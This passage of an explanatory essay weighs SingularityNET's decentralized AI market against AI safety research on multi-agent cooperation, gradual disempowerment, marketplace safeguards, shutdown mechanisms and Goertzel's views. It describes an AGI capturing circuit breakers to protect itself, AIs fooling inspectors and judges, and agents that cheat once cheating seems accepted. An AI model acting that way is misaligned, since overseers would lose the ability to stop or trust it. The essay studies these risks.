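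An experiment by Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes, which Hammond and colleagues describe, suggests that it also matters a great deal which company builds a model. Copies of one model played a game in which each player gains by being selfish but the group does better when players share. Each new generation could inherit successful strategies from the last. Groups of Claude agents cooperated 80% to 90% of the time throughout. GPT-4 agents started at about 70% and declined, and Gemini agents often fell below 60%. The game was the same for all three, so the differences came from the models, which their companies had built in private. An open setting may help, but nobody has shown that it can make up for models that are uncooperative to begin with.

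### Losing control without a takeover

At the Panama summit, Anders Sandberg warned that people could gradually lose influence even to well-aligned AI. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument about economies and governments in *Gradual Disempowerment*. These systems serve people fairly well partly because they depend on human work. Labor receives about 60% of US national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. If AI did most of the work, wages would shrink, and companies would have less reason to make what people want. A government that got its tax revenue from AI companies would also have less reason to listen to voters.

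Competition pushes companies to remove human checks on their AIs. A company that asks a person to approve every purchase may need a day for a deal that its rival's AI closes in a second. If customers prefer the faster company, the careful one has to give up its checks or go out of business. This can happen even if none of the AIs has bad goals, and adding more AIs from more makers would only increase the pressure, so rivalry between AIs does not protect against this danger.

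Decentralized ownership might help more than decentralized AI. Kulveit and colleagues accept that people could still live well from owning capital or from government payments, though with less influence over what the economy produces. If ordinary people around the world owned the network's AIs, they would at least receive the income. SingularityNET is far from ownership that broad, since its token sale had a little over 4,000 buyers.

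*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes forecasts of this kind for assuming uninterrupted progress in AI. The objection is reasonable, because a long pause in progress would give institutions time to adapt. But SingularityNET's leaders can hardly rely on it, since Goertzel expects AGI by 2029.

### A market with safeguards

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) argues that the first AGI could be a "patchwork" of many narrower agents that hire and help each other. SingularityNET was founded on this idea, and the paper cites a 2019 paper that Goertzel co-wrote as one of the idea's sources.

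The founders of SingularityNET hoped for a patchwork AGI, whereas Tomašev and colleagues treat it as a danger that needs governing. It might have no clear moment of arrival, so nobody would know when to test it. It could also appear suddenly, if someone wrote a better program for dividing tasks among existing agents. All five authors work at Google DeepMind, part of a company that SingularityNET wants to challenge, but they make one of the best arguments for a network like SingularityNET's. They suggest that many agents may be easier to govern than one AGI, because people can watch and regulate transactions between agents more easily than the thoughts inside a single mind.

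That advantage depends on the market's rules. The table compares some of the safeguards they propose with what SingularityNET has.

| Safeguard | Proposal | SingularityNET |
|---|---|---|
| Insulation | Guarded channels between the market and the outside world | Sellers run programs on their own servers, with no common barrier |
| Identity | Every agent has a verified legal owner | A listing identifies an account, which may be anonymous |
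| Deposits | A seller loses a bond for malicious or negligent work | The escrow contract holds the customer's money and none of the seller's |
| Checking work | An AI judge checks the result before the seller gets paid | The customer authorizes payment before seeing the result |
| Reputation | Agents that break trust quickly lose access | Customer ratings, with the full algorithm still in research |
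| Circuit breakers | Automatic limits or a pause when activity looks dangerous | No known equivalent for services |
| Records | Logs that trace harm back to a decision | Ethereum records payments, and the alliance plans fuller logs on ASI:Chain |

Some of these would be fairly easy to add. A smart contract could hold a seller's bond as easily as a customer's deposit, though somebody would have to judge when the seller should lose it. Insulation would be much harder, because customers want services that affect the real world. An earlier paper, *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), classifies such markets by whether people designed them deliberately and by how freely they connect with the human economy. SingularityNET's market is deliberate but very open, so harm inside it would spread to the human economy.

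If a careful seller has to charge more to cover the cost of testing, customers who cannot tell that its AI is safer will choose a careless seller. Tomašev and colleagues would give safe agents certificates that justify a higher price, and would tax activity that harms others. They do not expect any one measure to be enough. Four safeguards that each miss 10% of dangerous behavior would together miss one case in 10,000 if they failed independently. But an AI that could fool a human inspector, an AI judge and a rating system in the same way would remove most of that protection.

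### Who could stop a harmful service

Suppose a service on the marketplace searches hospital networks for weaknesses and sells what it finds to criminals. SingularityNET could remove it from the website or replace the Registry with one that leaves it out. Neither step would shut the service down, because it runs on the seller's server and anyone who knows the address can still use it.

At present the police could probably go to the company that hosts the server. The marketplace is therefore easier to police than its publicity suggests, but only because its computing is fairly conventional. But the seller could move to a country that does not cooperate, and if the code is open, someone else could start a copy. Hammond and colleagues warn that open-source agents may be hard to restrain after release, and that it can be unclear who is legally responsible when neither the developer nor the user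 intended the harm.

Subcontracting makes a shutdown harder. If a service hires three agents, each of those hires three more, and so on for five levels, 363 other agents are working on the task. Turning off the original service leaves the rest running. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want a market to track every task that one agent passes to another, so that an authorized person can stop all of them. SingularityNET's contracts do not record which job each payment belongs to.

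Hyperon could present a more serious problem if it ran as planned on many independently owned computers, because a network designed to survive a failed computer would also survive an owner's attempt to switch it off. Goertzel's proposal to divide the AGI's most sensitive skills among many machines might solve this. If running those skills took any 60 of 100 machines, the owners of 41 could stop them by refusing to take part. He intended this to prevent theft, but it might be more valuable as a way to stop the AGI, provided that the 41 owners were real people who could act quickly and that the AGI had not already learned to manage without them.

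Any effective way to stop an AI gives power to whoever controls it. Tomašev and colleagues concede that their safeguards need some central enforcement, and that powerful people or the AGI itself might capture it. A company that controlled the circuit breakers could shut down its competitors, and an AGI that controlled them could protect itself. One compromise would be to make it much easier to pause a service than to ban it permanently. For example, any two of nine independent safety bodies could suspend a service for two days, but a ban would need seven. The network would then have a few operators with limited powers, which would make it less decentralized than having none but much safer.

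### Goertzel's replies

In September 2025, shortly before the Istanbul summit, Goertzel published an essay replying to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. According to The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, the book's thesis is that the leading AI companies are trying to build AI that is smarter than people at everything, and that life on Earth will end if they succeed. Goertzel objected that such scenarios usually assume a single developer. He thought an AGI built and governed by thousands or millions of people would be much less likely to have narrow and destructive goals, and he called decentralized development "technically safer."

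This is a good answer to the fear that one company will give an AGI selfish goals, but not to the fear that an AGI will have goals nobody chose, because a million people can fail to teach a machine what they want just as one company can. A reader who commented on Goertzel's essay quoted the book as saying, as its thesis, that disaster follows if any group, anywhere, builds a superintelligence with anything like current methods. On that view, more developers mean more chances of disaster, as in the calculation with 100 systems.

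The same quotation suggests a better defense. Goertzel says his team designed Hyperon for reflection and moral agency and that it differs greatly from language models, so the book's argument about current methods might not apply to it. But he would need to show that the difference makes Hyperon safer. Also, OmegaClaw, the agent his colleagues have running, still depends on ordinary language models.

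Goertzel also argued that intelligence and kindness tend to go together. Mammals are generally more intelligent and more compassionate than reptiles, and people care about a wider range of creatures than most other mammals do. He saw a hint of the same connection in language models, since training can influence their values. But mammals evolved to raise helpless young and many live in groups, which may explain their warmth better than intelligence does, and an AI has no such history. Vaid's agents also show how fragile trained behavior can be, because a model that nearly always followed the rules when acting alone broke them after reading one example of cheating that had been accepted.

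He admitted that nothing can guarantee a good outcome. He was more worried about the years between early AGI and superintelligence, when mass unemployment in poor countries could lead to terrorism and fascist crackdowns, and an AGI might develop in a violent world. Decentralized ownership could help if it spread the income widely. He also repeated his fear that public alarm would drive development underground or hand it to a small elite. Badly designed restrictions could do serious harm in these ways, but that does not make a misaligned AGI any less dangerous.

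In his September 2026 essay, Goertzel described evil as something that happens to systems rather than a kind of agent. In his theory, every mind has a drive to preserve itself and a drive to become something more, and it goes wrong when either is out of balance. A mind that protects itself too much becomes rigid, and one that changes too fast becomes grandiose. This can happen to a person, a company or a group of people and AIs, and he wrote that it had happened to him more than once.

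The theory fits some of the evidence well. Vaid found that ordinary models cheated once the group seemed to approve, without needing a malicious agent to start it. The theory also explains why a search for bad AIs might miss the next flash crash. Goertzel agrees on this point with researchers who study multi-agent risks.

But Goertzel's theory counts against an open market. He writes that minds usually lose their balance when they struggle with others over limited resources, as sellers do when they compete for customers. He also argues that dishonesty becomes normal in large societies of strangers, but cannot among fifty people who see each other every day. SingularityNET wants to connect billions of agents, most of which would be strangers to each other. If his theory is right, the network needs strong institutions to keep its agents honest before it grows. At present it has customer ratings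 and a foundation that can remove a service from a website.
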